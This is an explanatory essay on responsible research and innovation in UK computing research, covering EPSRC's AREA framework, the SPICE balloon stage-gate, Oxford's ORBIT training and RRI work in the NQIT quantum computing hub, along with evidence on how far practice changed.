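# The Oxford Responsible Technology Institute and responsible research and innovation in computing

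## What responsible research and innovation is, and where the AREA framework came from

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is an approach to science and technology in which researchers consider the social effects of their work early, together with people from outside their field, and change the work in response to what they learn. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main UK public funder of computing and engineering research, describes it as a process for promoting science and innovation "that are socially desirable and undertaken in the public interest". The idea entered British and European research policy around 2010, under two names. Many academics write "responsible innovation", and *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation* (Owen, Pansera and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes that term from the European Commission's "RRI", which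 concentrated on gender, science education, open access, research ethics and public engagement. EPSRC called its framework "responsible innovation" in 2013 and now calls the same framework "responsible research and innovation".

RRI responds to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. A young technology is easy to change, but its harms are hard to foresee. By the time the harms are clear, companies have invested in the technology, people depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Owen and Goldberg (2010), in *Responsible Innovation*, start from the similar observation that people understand some of an invention's wider effects only after it appears, and that rules come later still. Advocates of RRI accept that forecasting can't solve this problem, but they think researchers can still do something useful early on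 by working through a range of possible effects and keeping the project open to change.

Regulation tends to come late in that sequence, since lawmakers need a recognisable product or harm to write rules about. Ethics review comes early, but it mostly covers the conduct of a study, such as whether participants have given consent and whether their data are safe. RRI also covers why anyone wants the technology and who stands to gain from it, which regulation and ethics review usually leave out. EPSRC says that RRI includes questions of risk and regulation and goes beyond them. Owen and colleagues argue that the existing duties of research integrity and ethics may well be enough for fundamental work with no expected application, but are arguably too little for research funded in the hope of a product or an economic return.

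At Oxford, the approach is based in the Responsible Technology Institute (RTI), part of the Department of Computer Science. Its stated mission is to draw together research that matters to academia, policy and industry, advise government, and foster public dialogue on responsible innovation. Marina Jirotka, Professor of Human Centred Computing, is the director, and Reuben Binns is co-director. The institute dates from 2020. On 1 May that year, the University of Oxford announced a £7 million gift from Amazon Web Services in *Oxford University and Amazon Web Services create a test-bed for cloud-based research* (2020). Jirotka said in the announcement that the money would help to "lay the foundations" for such an institute and carry existing work on responsible innovation into industry. The university's *Responsible Technology Institute* entry lists a start date of 1 September 2020 and an end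 date of 30 September 2025. The end date probably belongs to a funding period, because the RTI also lists academic visitors for Hilary term 2026.

Jirotka's group had been working on RRI for years before it had an institute. It had worked with De Montfort University to adapt the AREA framework (anticipate, reflect, engage, act) to computing and to set up a training service called ORBIT. It had also tried RRI inside the UK quantum technologies programme. AREA itself came from outside Oxford. EPSRC published it in 2013, drawing on work by Richard Owen and Jack Stilgoe at the University of Exeter and Phil Macnaghten at Durham University, and its policy still credits all three.

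### From a risk register to a framework

EPSRC's first formal attempt at RRI was a risk register. In 2009 the council invited Owen to help scope a funding call on nanoscience for carbon capture, and together they made the register one of the call's criteria. Applicants had to list any environmental, health or societal impacts of the research or its intended uses, describe the risk of each in words, estimate how uncertain that judgement was, and say who in the team would be responsible for managing the risk. Peer reviewers read the registers, and the funding panel treated them as a secondary criterion. According to *Responsible Innovation*, a University of Exeter submission to the national assessment of university research, EPSRC had never before formally asked applicants to reflect on the wider effects of their work.

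Owen presented the answers at a workshop in London in April 2010, and EPSRC (2010) reported that applicants had filled in the registers conservatively. They wrote mainly about dangers to their own health from making and handling nanomaterials, and identified few effects on the environment and none on society.

The form was largely at fault because it asked for identifiable risks with an estimate for each, so applicants listed hazards they could already identify with reasonable confidence. It was poorly suited to broader questions, such as what removing carbon from the air on a large scale might mean for a society. The call also didn't ask applicants to explain the purpose of their research. A few teams, mostly ones that already combined engineers, natural scientists and social scientists, proposed on their own initiative to look for impacts as they emerged or to ask the public whether such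 impacts would be acceptable. The delegates in London thought the experiment was worth continuing, though at the level of whole research programmes, and they worried about how peer reviewers would handle it.

Public dialogue also informed the framework. EPSRC had already used public discussions to shape a call on nanoscience for healthcare, and participants in those discussions favoured research that would give people more control over their own health. In a 2010 dialogue on synthetic biology, members of the public wanted scientists to think harder about the implications of their research and funders to rethink how they fund it. Macnaghten had also coordinated DEEPEN, a European project that ran from 2006 to 2009 and held focus groups on nanotechnology. *Governing science and technology responsibly*, the University of Durham's own submission to the national assessment, traces the framework's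 emphasis on anticipation and inclusive deliberation partly to that project.

EPSRC had its own reasons to be interested in responsible innovation. In *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective*, Murphy, Parry and Walls (2016) quote a senior staff member as saying that the council's portfolio had moved from theoretical physics and chemistry towards potentially disruptive fields such as synthetic biology, geoengineering and robotics. Their interviewees often mentioned agricultural biotechnology, which public controversy had already damaged. EPSRC's motive was therefore partly defensive, although Murphy and colleagues caution against seeing it as only that.

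Owen and Macnaghten proposed a general framework to EPSRC in the autumn of 2010. Stilgoe joined them the following summer, when a grant of about £55,000 from the Economic and Social Research Council began. *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) set out the framework's four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. EPSRC preferred plain verbs, so when it announced its commitment to the framework in October 2013, it reworded the dimensions as anticipate, reflect, engage and act, without changing their substance.

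### What the four verbs ask for

To **anticipate**, researchers describe and analyse the impacts their work might have, intended or not. EPSRC tells them not to try to predict. They should identify a range of possible economic, social and environmental effects, including some the team would not otherwise have discussed. The 2009 registers contained almost no effects like these.

Under **Reflect**, researchers examine why they are doing the work, what they are assuming, and what they do not know. A team that has done this properly can state its motives and areas of ignorance clearly enough for an outsider to challenge them.

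**Engage** covers that challenge. EPSRC wants researchers to open their visions and questions to wider debate "in an inclusive way", wording that reflects the original term, inclusion. The aim is to hear views and objections that the team does not already hold while there is still time to use them, so telling the public about a finished plan would not be enough.

**Act** means using what is learned from anticipating, reflecting and engaging to influence the direction of the research. Those three activities can produce thoughtful documents without changing the project, so acting should result in an identifiable decision, such as a different design, a delay, a new application or a halt. Owen's group also placed this duty on institutions and looked for governance mechanisms that would tie reflection to action. Their main trial of such a mechanism was on a research project involving a balloon.

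### The SPICE balloon

The Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) project set out to investigate whether particles sprayed into the stratosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, as large volcanic eruptions do. Three research councils funded it in 2010, with EPSRC contributing most of the money. The project included a planned outdoor test in which a tethered balloon would hold up a one-kilometre hose, a twentieth of the full scale, and the team would pump about 150 litres of water through it.

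Two bathloads of water over an empty field pose very little danger, so a conventional risk assessment would have given little reason to object. The test was contentious because it would have been the first British field trial of a technology that could manage solar radiation, and people who disliked that prospect had good reason to object at the start.

The councils therefore put a stage-gate before the test. A stage-gate, which comes from business management, is a planned stopping point where a project must meet set criteria before it continues. Owen developed five criteria from the unfinished framework. One required a plan to manage the risks if the test malfunctioned. The others, as the University of Durham describes them, concerned wider implications and required the team to anticipate, reflect and deliberate with the public and stakeholders on what the research was for and where it could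 lead. An independent panel would assess the team's answers and, according to Fondazione Bassetti's (2013) summary of the 2013 paper, recommend to the councils whether the test should proceed and on what conditions. The panel was not fully independent, because its chair, Macnaghten, had helped design the framework, which was undergoing its first serious trial.

The panel met in June 2011 and asked for more work on three of the five criteria. It wanted a communications plan, a review of the risks and uncertainties of solar radiation management, and broader engagement with stakeholders. In September the SPICE team still announced that it would run the test within a few months. A heated argument followed in the press, and 50 non-governmental organisations signed a letter demanding that the project be stopped. EPSRC consulted Macnaghten and postponed the test so that the team could do the outstanding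 work. In May 2012 the team called off the test without having flown the balloon, and carried on with the rest of SPICE, which was mostly modelling and laboratory work.

Accounts differ on how far the gate caused the cancellation. The University of Durham states that applying the framework "led to the withdrawal" of the trial, but universities write these submissions to show that their research had effects, so the claim may be overstated. The statements in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012) give a more mixed picture. Matthew Watson, the Bristol scientist who led SPICE, stressed that he was giving his personal views and offered three reasons: no international agreement governed such experiments, there was a patent application, and discussing both matters properly would take so long that the test would lose its value to the project.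 Postponing the test would therefore have meant cancelling it in practice. Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the team, blamed the gate more directly, saying that EPSRC had not given permission and that the team had "had enough of waiting". Peter Cox, who had directed the workshop that produced SPICE, thought the uncleared gate was sufficient reason to postpone the test but regretted the cancellation.

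The patent was a real difficulty. Before anyone proposed SPICE, Hunt and a consultant, Peter Davidson, had applied for a patent on apparatus for dispersing particles into the stratosphere from a balloon or airship. Davidson was later a mentor at the workshop where SPICE took shape, though by Davidson's own account not in the discussions of SPICE itself. Cressey's *Nature* news report, *Canceled*, quotes Watson calling the application "a potentially significant conflict of interest" and saying that the project team learned the details only a year into the work. Davidson replied that EPSRC had known about possible intellectual property before it approved the project. The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled* also reports that the funders knew of the potential conflict before they awarded the grant. The councils opened an external investigation, and Cressey reported no suggestion that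 anyone had behaved improperly.

The gate explains the delay well. Without it, the team might have launched in autumn 2011 as announced, unless the campaign against the project had stopped it first. The cancellation has several causes, and none of these accounts credits the panel with revealing the patent. An EPSRC manager quoted in the University of Exeter's submission said that the team decided "in part" because of the reviews under the framework, which seems about right. Murphy and colleagues noted in 2016 that the only critical reflections then available on the case came from scholars who had taken part in it. SPICE is good evidence that a funder can use RRI to delay an experiment, but weaker evidence that the deliberation changed the scientists' minds, since Hunt, for one, still hoped to fly some kind of test under another project.

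### What EPSRC expects now

EPSRC could enforce the gate because it controlled the money for the test. Its general policy is much less strict. Owen and colleagues, who studied RRI at EPSRC and the universities it funds from 2008 to 2018, found that it was firmly established within the council before 2013 but had since made limited progress among university researchers, where it met competing ideas of what responsible science requires. Two of the four authors had helped design the framework, so they had no obvious motive to understate its success.

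EPSRC last updated the policy on 20 January 2026. EPSRC expects researchers to work ethically and legally, reflect on their motivations, and consider the wider effects and value of their work. They should talk to the public and other stakeholders about these "where appropriate", and tell EPSRC and their institution about concerns or dilemmas as they come up. Universities and other funded organisations should respect RRI principles and help their researchers develop the skills this requires, which EPSRC admits will be unfamiliar to some.

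Much of the policy is optional. EPSRC does not prescribe a method, and it accepts that detailed consideration may be "premature or even unwarranted" for some research. It says an RRI approach may be highly recommended or even required in other areas, but does not specify which. It recommends that every researcher show awareness of and commitment to the principles, and it invites applicants to request funding for RRI as part of a grant. The policy relies mainly on a promise to give RRI a prominent place in funding plans and in the assessment of proposals. It sets out no sanction for researchers or universities that ignore the expectations, and no check on whether they are meeting them once a grant has begun.

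## How AREA was adapted to computing and taught through ORBIT

EPSRC left researchers to work out how to apply AREA, and computer scientists could copy little from the framework's first test cases, nanoparticles and a climate balloon. In 2011 the council funded a project on ethical issues in information and communications technology (ICT). The project took on RRI as its theme and became the Framework for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT (FRRIICT). Marina Jirotka led it from the University of Oxford, with Bernd Stahl, then director of the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility at De Montfort University in Leicester, as co-investigator. Before adapting AREA, they asked people in computing what they thought they were responsible for.

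### What people in computing thought

The team held 67 interviews. *Responsible Research and Innovation* (Eden, Jirotka and Stahl, 2013) lists 48 academics in computer science and related subjects, from doctoral students to professors, and 11 members of funding bodies. The other eight interviewees came from companies, professional organisations and charities. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and the team transcribed the recordings and looked for recurring themes. They chose to cover many fields thinly, partly to raise awareness of RRI. The study is therefore a good guide to the range of opinion in British computing in 2012, but it does not reliably show how common each opinion was.

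Most of the researchers understood responsibility as obtaining consent, protecting data, keeping the laboratory safe and making experiments reproducible. Many thought the wider consequences were a matter for people closer to the market. A roboticist whose machine could throw a ball six metres said that how others used this ability was "not our part I think". Researchers who called their work fundamental often gave that as a reason not to consider its effects, although most of those in computer science departments described their projects as a mixture of fundamental and applied work. A professor of cybersecurity expected that researchers elsewhere in the world would carry on with a project even if someone judged it unethical.

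Some interviewees also feared losing a grant if they described possible harms in the application. That worry was reasonable, because application forms at the time covered only beneficial impact. Both funders and researchers were wary of giving the public a say. One funder thought it ridiculous to expect the public to judge proposals that the funder could barely follow, but saw a possible role for them in setting broad strategy.

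The same people readily named dilemmas in their own work, such as surveillance, automation that takes away jobs, and whether patients should be able to switch off a robot that looks after them. Towards the end of many interviews, some conceded that nobody had ever asked them to think about such things. Eden and colleagues concluded that the word "responsibility" might be an obstacle. Engineers who design for privacy already imagine how someone could misuse a system and then look for a fix, so the team suggested presenting social harms in the same way, as a "problem space".

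### From five concerns to four Ps

In *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age* (2017), Jirotka, Grimpe and colleagues picked out five concerns from this work and grouped them under four headings: product, process, people and purpose.

Product covers the difficulty of predicting how software will be used. Software can perform almost any task that involves logical operations, so companies and users can put it to uses its makers never considered. Process covers what the team called the "rhythm of ICT". A programmer can finish a piece of software and see it go viral the same day, with little or no oversight, whereas results in the physical sciences tend to arrive more slowly. People covers two concerns. So many individuals contribute to a modern system, particularly an open-source one, that it is hard to say who should be held responsible for what it does, and specialists from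 different disciplines often struggle to understand one another's language. Purpose covers convergence. As technologies merge, the boundaries between systems blur, and it becomes harder to tell what a given piece of research is for.

This sorting into four Ps is less strict than it appears. In the 2013 paper, "many hands" and convergence appear in the discussion of earlier computer ethics literature, not in the interview findings. ORBIT's later version of the framework also moves the malleability of software from product to purpose. The four Ps are probably best treated as prompts that make a team look in more places, rather than as categories that the interviews uncovered.

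Jirotka and colleagues wanted researchers to adapt the framework to their circumstances and keep questioning it, rather than treat its headings as a fixed procedure. They argued that no one can write a general definition of responsible computing for every project to meet, because citizens of a democracy disagree about which technologies are acceptable and have competing interests. They also wanted computer scientists to "talk back" to advocates of RRI, since computing already had useful methods, such as participatory design, in which future users help to design a system.

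They acknowledged that the framework "is not a panacea, and it cannot do miracles", because many of the disputes involve directly opposed interests. They hoped it would help people understand their own and others' positions, and so improve the debate. They said less about a drawback of the flexible approach. If nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like, a funder has little to check, and a team can answer every question without changing its work.

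### The sixteen cells

Combining the four AREA verbs with the four Ps produces a grid of sixteen cells. The 2017 paper calls the result AREA Plus, but AREA-4P became the usual name. The table gives one question for each cell, adapted from the handbook for ORBIT's *RRI Foundation Course* (2020).

| | Process | Product | Purpose | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anticipate** | Is the planned method acceptable? | Will the products be socially desirable? | Why should this research be undertaken? | Have we included the right stakeholders? |
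| **Reflect** | Which mechanisms help us reflect on the process? | What might be the potential use? | Is the research controversial? | Who will take responsibility if things go wrong? |
| **Engage** | How do we engage a wide group of stakeholders? | What do those stakeholders think of the product? | Is the research agenda acceptable? | For whom is the research done? |
| **Act** | How can your research structure become flexible? | What must we do to ensure social desirability? | How do we ensure that the implied future is desirable? | Who matters? |

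Below the questions, the handbook lists methods a team could use, which vary in quality. The Reflect row has many useful suggestions, such as stage-gates, misuse cases and studying a technology where people use it. In the Engage row, three of the four cells offer little beyond "public engagement mechanisms". Much of the Act row covers the training and infrastructure researchers need, which is useful to a university but does little to help a team decide what to change in its own project.

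To see how the grid could affect decisions, suppose a university team is developing software that listens to calls to a doctor's surgery and picks out the patients who need an appointment that day.

- **Anticipate and purpose.** Asked why anyone should undertake the research, the team says that it will shorten telephone queues. A doctor replies that missed emergencies matter more. Software tuned for speed will make different mistakes from software tuned for caution, so the team has to choose between these aims before it trains the system.
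- **Reflect and product.** The team considers other potential uses and realises that an insurer might want to analyse callers' voices for signs of illness. It could decide to delete the recordings once it has transcribed them, or refuse to license the voice analysis on its own.
- **Engage and people.** The team had assumed that it was doing the research for patients. Patients who stammer say that they would hang up on a machine, and receptionists say that they often recognise an emergency from a caller they know. The team could give up the idea of replacing receptionists and have the software flag urgent calls for them instead.
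- **Act and process.** To make the project flexible enough to use what it learns, the team adds a stage-gate. It will not process live calls until tests show that the software misses no more emergencies among people who stammer than among other callers. A failed test would delay the trial, so the team needs to allow time and money for that when it applies for the grant.

### ORBIT and its tools

EPSRC paid for a second project, the Observatory for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT (ORBIT), to bring the framework to working researchers. Jirotka and Stahl led the project, which began in January 2017. De Montfort University valued it at £450,000 in its 2021 research-assessment entry for *Responsible research and innovation in the digital age* (2017). ORBIT launched publicly at the Palace of Westminster on 30 January 2018. De Montfort University's *DMU and Oxford University to lead significant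 new technology ethics project* (2018) lists training courses, workshops, help with grant proposals, online resources and an open-access journal among ORBIT's services.

The grant ended around the start of 2022. The team had already set up a successor in 2020, a not-for-profit company called ORBIT-RRI Ltd. Its members are the two universities and three directors, including Stahl, who has since moved to the University of Nottingham. ORBIT sells training and consultancy and puts any surplus into free tools and courses. It advertises its courses as a way to meet EPSRC's training requirement. ORBIT therefore has a financial interest in the demand for RRI training, which is relevant to reading its account of the results.

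ORBIT's main course lasts one day. In the 2020 version, participants sorted cards naming groups in society by whose opinion should count in research, discussed case studies and analysed their own projects. In the current version, they also draw up an action plan. ORBIT warns in its handbook that RRI takes time and money, and that anticipation may miss "the key problems of tomorrow".

Researchers can also assess their own projects with an online questionnaire, which produces a radar graph of strengths and weaknesses. The 2020 version had eight axes. Two of them, anticipation and reflection, came from AREA. The other six were the European Commission's RRI topics, including open access, gender equality and public engagement. "Act" had no axis, so a project could score well without having changed. ORBIT now emphasises action more. Its *The EPSRC AREA framework, explained for researchers* says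 that without action the other three verbs become "an audit trail rather than a working method".

The other main tool estimates how much RRI a project needs. *RRI intensity* (De Heaver, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) introduced it and partly withdrew the argument of the 2017 paper. Jirotka and Stahl, who co-wrote both papers, now accepted that appeals to researchers' creativity had made RRI hard for beginners to plan, budget for and justify. They pointed out that surgeons had resisted checklists but made fewer errors once they used them, although they did not propose a checklist for RRI.

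Their method has three steps. The team first estimates how close to practical use its technology will be when the project ends, on a nine-point scale that NASA devised. It then counts how many of the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals the technology could affect, for better or worse, and says whether it can quantify the effect. These two answers give an "innovation potential" score from 1 to 5. Finally, the team looks up this score and the nine-point estimate in a table to find an intensity level, also from 1 to 5. Departmental oversight may be enough at a low level, and a high level may call for stage-gates and the involvement of policymakers.

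The chapter's example is a tool that shows parents how many data trackers a children's game contains. It affects one goal, health and wellbeing, in a way that is hard to quantify, so its innovation potential is 2. Since the tool is almost ready for market, its intensity level is 4, which might mean holding focus groups or juries of parents and children.

The chapter and ORBIT's handbook score unquantified effects differently. In the chapter, an unquantified effect raises the innovation potential less than a quantified one, but in the handbook it raises it more. A project at the earliest stage of research with unquantified effects on two goals needs level 2 by the chapter's tables and level 5 by the handbook's. The handbook's rule seems better, because not knowing the size of an effect is a reason for more care.

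Both versions also tend to assign less work to early research, although the Collingridge dilemma suggests that changing direction is easiest then. De Heaver and colleagues reply that people can better understand the consequences of a mature technology, and that even the most basic research needs some reflection. They would also assign the top level to a few technologies with significant risks, such as quantum computing, at any stage. They called the method "as yet untested in real-world scenarios".

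De Montfort University says that ORBIT taught about 1,000 PhD students in 22 of EPSRC's doctoral training centres, the university programmes in which the council funds groups of PhD students. More recently, ORBIT has claimed to have trained over 6,000 researchers at 32 institutions. These figures don't measure whether people remembered the training a year later or changed their projects because of it. Finding out would require following the projects afterwards, and ideally comparing them with similar projects whose researchers had no training.

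### Whether practice changed

The most thorough evidence on uptake concerns EPSRC's policy and mostly predates ORBIT. Owen and colleagues found limited progress in universities. They interviewed 11 EPSRC staff and 13 academics with direct experience of RRI. They also searched for the terms "responsible innovation", "responsible research and innovation" and "AREA framework" in 299 funding calls from 2013 to 2017 and in every proposal EPSRC received between April 2009 and February 2017. Finally, they read what 115 doctoral training centres told EPSRC in 2016 about their teaching on wider ethical issues, and discussed the findings with EPSRC staff.

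EPSRC mentioned RRI in 19% of the calls. The share rose from 5% in 2013 to about a third from 2015 onwards, but the wording became weaker as mentions became more common. In 59% of the calls that mentioned RRI, the council merely pointed applicants to the framework, usually in a standard paragraph at the end. Only two calls linked RRI to the assessment of proposals.

In no year did more than 1.5% of proposals contain any of the search terms. Outside themed calls, where researchers chose their own subjects, only eight proposals in eight years contained one, and EPSRC funded two of them. Applicants mentioned RRI more where EPSRC pressed harder for it. Quantum technologies, the doctoral centres and synthetic biology, where EPSRC had strongly encouraged or required RRI, accounted for 81% of the money that went to projects mentioning it.

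The results from the doctoral centres were similar. Although 91% reported some activity related to ethics, only 3.5%, or about four centres, described RRI training based on AREA. Each centre had only 100 words for its answer, so a few may have left out relevant teaching. The keyword searches would also miss de facto RRI, which is responsible practice that researchers don't call RRI, and would count an applicant who copied in the phrase but did nothing about it. Even so, the numbers are so low that these errors are unlikely to hide widespread adoption of the framework.

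Owen and colleagues give several reasons for the low uptake. Government policy rewarded research for economic growth, and many academics saw RRI as a threat to their independence or as irrelevant to their subject. One interviewee reported the view that physics succeeds because it "only deals in facts of nature". Universities offered few resources and no career reward for RRI, so it could be a risky use of a junior researcher's time. Those who did take it up often reduced it to something familiar, such as research integrity or a public talk. RRI also depended on a handful of enthusiasts. One interviewee thought it was strongest in EPSRC's computing portfolio, but only because the person in charge believed in it. If that person left, the interviewee expected "a very strong uphill battle".

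Computing researchers had told the FRRIICT team much the same in 2012, when they worried about their grants and treated fundamental research as outside the discussion. Better questions would not remove those obstacles, so Owen and colleagues recommend changing the incentives. Above all, they want the national assessment of university research to examine whether RRI has been part of strategic research and what difference it made. They acknowledge that a harsh reader could call their findings a failure of policy, but they prefer to see RRI as an idea whose meaning people are still negotiating.

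The study can't show whether ORBIT's training works, because its data on proposals end in February 2017, a month after ORBIT began, and the doctoral centres had submitted their answers before that. In 2013 EPSRC had only encouraged RRI training, but in its 2018 call for new doctoral centres it required AREA-based training for every student. It funded 75 centres the following year, and ORBIT's 22 would be a little under a third of them. The requirement probably did more than persuasion to get students to attend training, though it could not ensure that they used what they learned.

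Most evidence on the years since then comes from ORBIT. In an undated guide, ORBIT places most UK research institutions between levels 2 and 3 on its five-level scale of RRI maturity. In the version of the scale in De Heaver and colleagues' chapter, an organisation at level 2 is reacting to outside pressure and experimenting, while one at level 3 has defined RRI and built it into its processes. That would be an improvement on what Owen and colleagues found, but it is a training provider's estimate of how institutions are organised, and it doesn't show what their researchers do differently.

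## What the Oxford team did in the UK quantum technologies programme

EPSRC pressed harder for RRI in quantum technologies than in most of the research it funds, and one quantum project employed RRI specialists for five years. If RRI can redirect computing research, the effect was more likely to be visible in that project than in most others.

The government announced the UK National Quantum Technologies Programme in 2013, hoping to turn quantum physics into products. In November 2014 it named four university-led consortia, or hubs, to work on sensing (led from Birmingham), imaging (Glasgow), communications (York) and computing (Oxford). The Oxford hub, Networked Quantum Information Technologies (NQIT), ran until November 2019 and aimed to demonstrate a quantum computer that engineers could scale up. Quantum computers use effects such as superposition and entanglement to solve some problems,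 though not all, far faster than ordinary computers can.

All four hubs had to commit to RRI, but their leaders could decide how. Three hubs treated it largely as public engagement and left it to their own researchers, according to *Reading the road* (Ten Holter, Inglesant and Jirotka, 2021). Only NQIT had budgeted for a dedicated team. Marina Jirotka led the team, which included Philip Inglesant and Mark Hartswood, and Carolyn Ten Holter co-wrote the later studies. The team reported to NQIT's management board every quarter, so it had regular access to people who could change the hub's plans. The people who carried out the project also wrote the main studies of it, which the hub's EPSRC grant funded.

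Ten Holter and colleagues give the four hubs' funding as £270 million, but that was the budget of the whole programme. Johnston's *UK unveils £120m quantum-technology hubs* (2014) reported that the hubs would receive £120 million of it, and the UK National Quantum Technologies Programme's *Delivering the National Strategy for Quantum Technologies* (2021) gives the same figure. The confusion dates from the launch, when the University of Birmingham (2014) described the £270 million as money for research across the four hubs.

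### How the team worked

The team began with interviews, and by 2016 it had spoken to 31 people, including NQIT's researchers and directors, funders and commercial partners. It had also held workshops on future scenarios and read 43 project documents and more than 100 articles. *Thinking Ahead to a World with Quantum Computers*, a 2016 report on the field by Inglesant, Hartswood and Jirotka, sorted the issues by how soon they would matter. The immediate issue was how to talk about a technology when nobody knew what it would be able to do or when it would arrive. The next was trust, because users may have no way to check an answer that an ordinary computer can't reproduce. The longer-term issues were the effects on machine learning, on defence, and on the balance of power between ordinary citizens and the few organisations able to afford a quantum computer.

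Many of the recommendations were about communication. The team suggested that researchers call quantum effects "counter intuitive" instead of "spooky", and that the hub publish a "clock" showing how long an advance usually takes to get from the laboratory into use. It also wanted RRI "champions" among the researchers and said NQIT should be ready to change the direction of its innovation.

Two case studies followed. The first, on quantum machine learning, found that few people understood both fields and that quantum specialists dominated the work, so their methods might fall behind ordinary machine learning. Participants were reluctant to discuss social effects, and Ten Holter and colleagues suggest this was because the subject was still so theoretical.

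Discussion was easier in the second study, on defence and national security, because people in defence already plan for threats that don't yet exist. Workshop participants discussed terrorist use of quantum technology, stronger encryption, violations of privacy and possible regulation. They also asked whether the technology raised any new problems or only improved existing equipment. Participants in both studies wanted researchers to avoid hype.

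The team then took its work to all four hubs in a series of "roadshow" workshops, hoping that the other hubs would adopt NQIT's approach and join a common strategy. Ten Holter and colleagues say they learned a lot from the roadshows about how the other hubs understood RRI, but they don't report that any of those hubs changed its approach.

The last source of evidence was a public dialogue that EPSRC commissioned from the research agency Kantar Public in 2017. It involved roughly 100 paid participants, about 25 at each hub's location. A search for evidence in 2014 had found no direct data on what the public thought of quantum technologies. Most participants had heard the word "quantum" but knew little about what it meant. They welcomed uses in healthcare and humanitarian work, and worried about unequal access, profit being put before the public interest, and job losses. Support grew as people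 learned more, provided that proportionate governance was in place.

### What the researchers said

Many of the physicists and engineers thought of their work as neutral. "I'm building the device," one said. "So how it's being used is a secondary question." Another did not feel "wholly responsible", since people can misuse many things. Computing researchers had said much the same in Jirotka and Stahl's earlier project. Ten Holter and colleagues attribute this view to years of training that presents technology as value-free and to a lack of contact with other disciplines.

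Even people who accepted that anticipation mattered found it hard. One researcher found it "so difficult to predict" what basic research would lead to. The team had no good answer on timing either. It thought some decision points called for more reflection than others and mentioned stage-gates, but conceded that it can be hard to identify the right place for one.

Interviewees also described weak links between researchers and policymakers. Senior academics sit on committees and advise Parliament, so what policymakers hear from a project depends on what those academics prioritise. Several researchers complained that schools taught no basic quantum physics and that students arrived at university unprepared, but they had no easy way to tell anyone who could change the curriculum. The team recommended more direct, informal channels and suggested that research councils could act as go-betweens.

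More encouragingly, the team found examples of de facto RRI, though by a loose standard. Ten Holter and colleagues count the remark "Almost every decision that is made has to have risk associated with it" as consistent with reflection, but most engineers would probably agree with it however responsibly they worked. In 2016 the team had also counted informal discussions over coffee and outreach at science festivals. Recognising existing habits may be a tactful way to introduce RRI to physicists, but if the definition is this broad, finding de facto RRI in a project is weak evidence that it is run responsibly.

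Ten Holter and colleagues also state that researchers do imagine possible futures once they have suitable tools, such as RRI training. They support this with two quotations, but do not compare trained researchers with untrained ones or with the same people before training. One of the two people quoted is the researcher who did not feel wholly responsible.

### Whether studying visions leads to decisions

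*Asleep at the wheel?* (Inglesant, Ten Holter and colleagues, 2021) proposes that, if nobody can forecast the effects of quantum computing, RRI can instead examine the visions people already have of it. Forecasting a social effect requires guessing both what the machines will be able to do and what people will do with them, whereas visions exist now and can be studied. They attract investment, direct it towards some fields rather than others, and influence what people think the technology is for. The paper uses the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term for them, "sociotechnical imaginaries".

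The Oxford team describes three ideas about what quantum computers could do. The first is that they will be more powerful than any earlier computer and will transform medicine, materials and machine learning. The second, more modest, is that small, error-prone machines might soon do useful things such as simulating molecules. The third is "quantum supremacy", the point at which a quantum computer performs a calculation that no ordinary computer can. Google claimed to have reached it in 2019 with a task that took its processor 200 seconds and that it estimated would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. IBM's researchers estimated that a supercomputer would need only two and a half days, and the calculation probably had little practical use.

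Inglesant and colleagues worry that talk of supremacy encourages countries to treat research as a race. They cite Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s. Its planners intended artificial intelligence as a public good, but Americans feared Japanese domination, and the project became a contest between nations. They also give the example of robots, which people in the same decade imagined as direct replacements for manual workers. This vision made it harder for engineers to see where robots could be useful in factories.

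The argument is an improvement because it replaces a question nobody can answer with one that researchers can study. It is much less clear what anyone should do with the results. Inglesant and colleagues insist that there is still something to do under "act", but they name no decision that NQIT, EPSRC or the government took, or should have taken, after examining a vision. A funder that found it was paying for a race might, for example, spend more on shared facilities, and one that doubted the promise of early applications might release money only when a team reached agreed milestones. But both decisions would need someone who controlled a budget, as EPSRC did with the SPICE balloon, and the NQIT team could only advise.

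The paper's best example of a foreseen harm changing research is post-quantum cryptography. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet, so cryptographers are designing replacements before such a machine exists. Inglesant and colleagues reasonably call this de facto anticipatory governance, but Oxford's RRI work did not bring it about. Cryptographers had published a book on the subject in 2009, five years before NQIT began. The threat was also unusually definite, because they could show mathematically which kinds of encryption would fail. Post-quantum cryptography is therefore an example of successful forecasting, and offers little support for studying visions when forecasting fails.

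### No documented change of direction

The two 2021 papers draw on the whole NQIT project, but neither names an experiment, device or line of research that the hub started, stopped or changed because of RRI. Research priorities in quantum computing shifted in those years, as interest grew in what small, imperfect machines could do. Inglesant and colleagues cite this shift as a reason to keep repeating RRI exercises. They connect the new interest with a 2018 article by the physicist John Preskill and with better hardware, and don't suggest that RRI contributed.

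If RRI had influenced the research much, five years of work with access to the management board should have produced at least one example of a decision it changed. The team may have influenced decisions in ways that nobody recorded. It told researchers in 2016 that RRI would often mean staying interested and aware rather than "doing things differently", and changes in attitude leave little evidence. There may also have been few harmful choices to prevent because the technology was far from use, although the Collingridge dilemma implies that changing course is easiest at that stage.

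Only one of the four hubs, NQIT, had a specialist team. An outside evaluator could have asked whether NQIT's researchers made different choices about partners, applications or publication from those at the other hubs, but nobody seems to have done this. The comparison would have been imperfect because the hubs worked on different technologies and the roadshows reached all of them, but it would have been better evidence than interviews the team conducted itself.

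### From NQIT to the present hubs

The Quantum Computing and Simulation Hub, also led by Oxford, succeeded NQIT in December 2019. It did not initially fund specialist RRI staff, although the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had recommended continuing the work. The second round of hubs remained officially committed to RRI, but the team had to find money elsewhere. The hub's plans are some evidence of how much its leaders and funders valued the team, though they may have had other reasons for spending the money differently.

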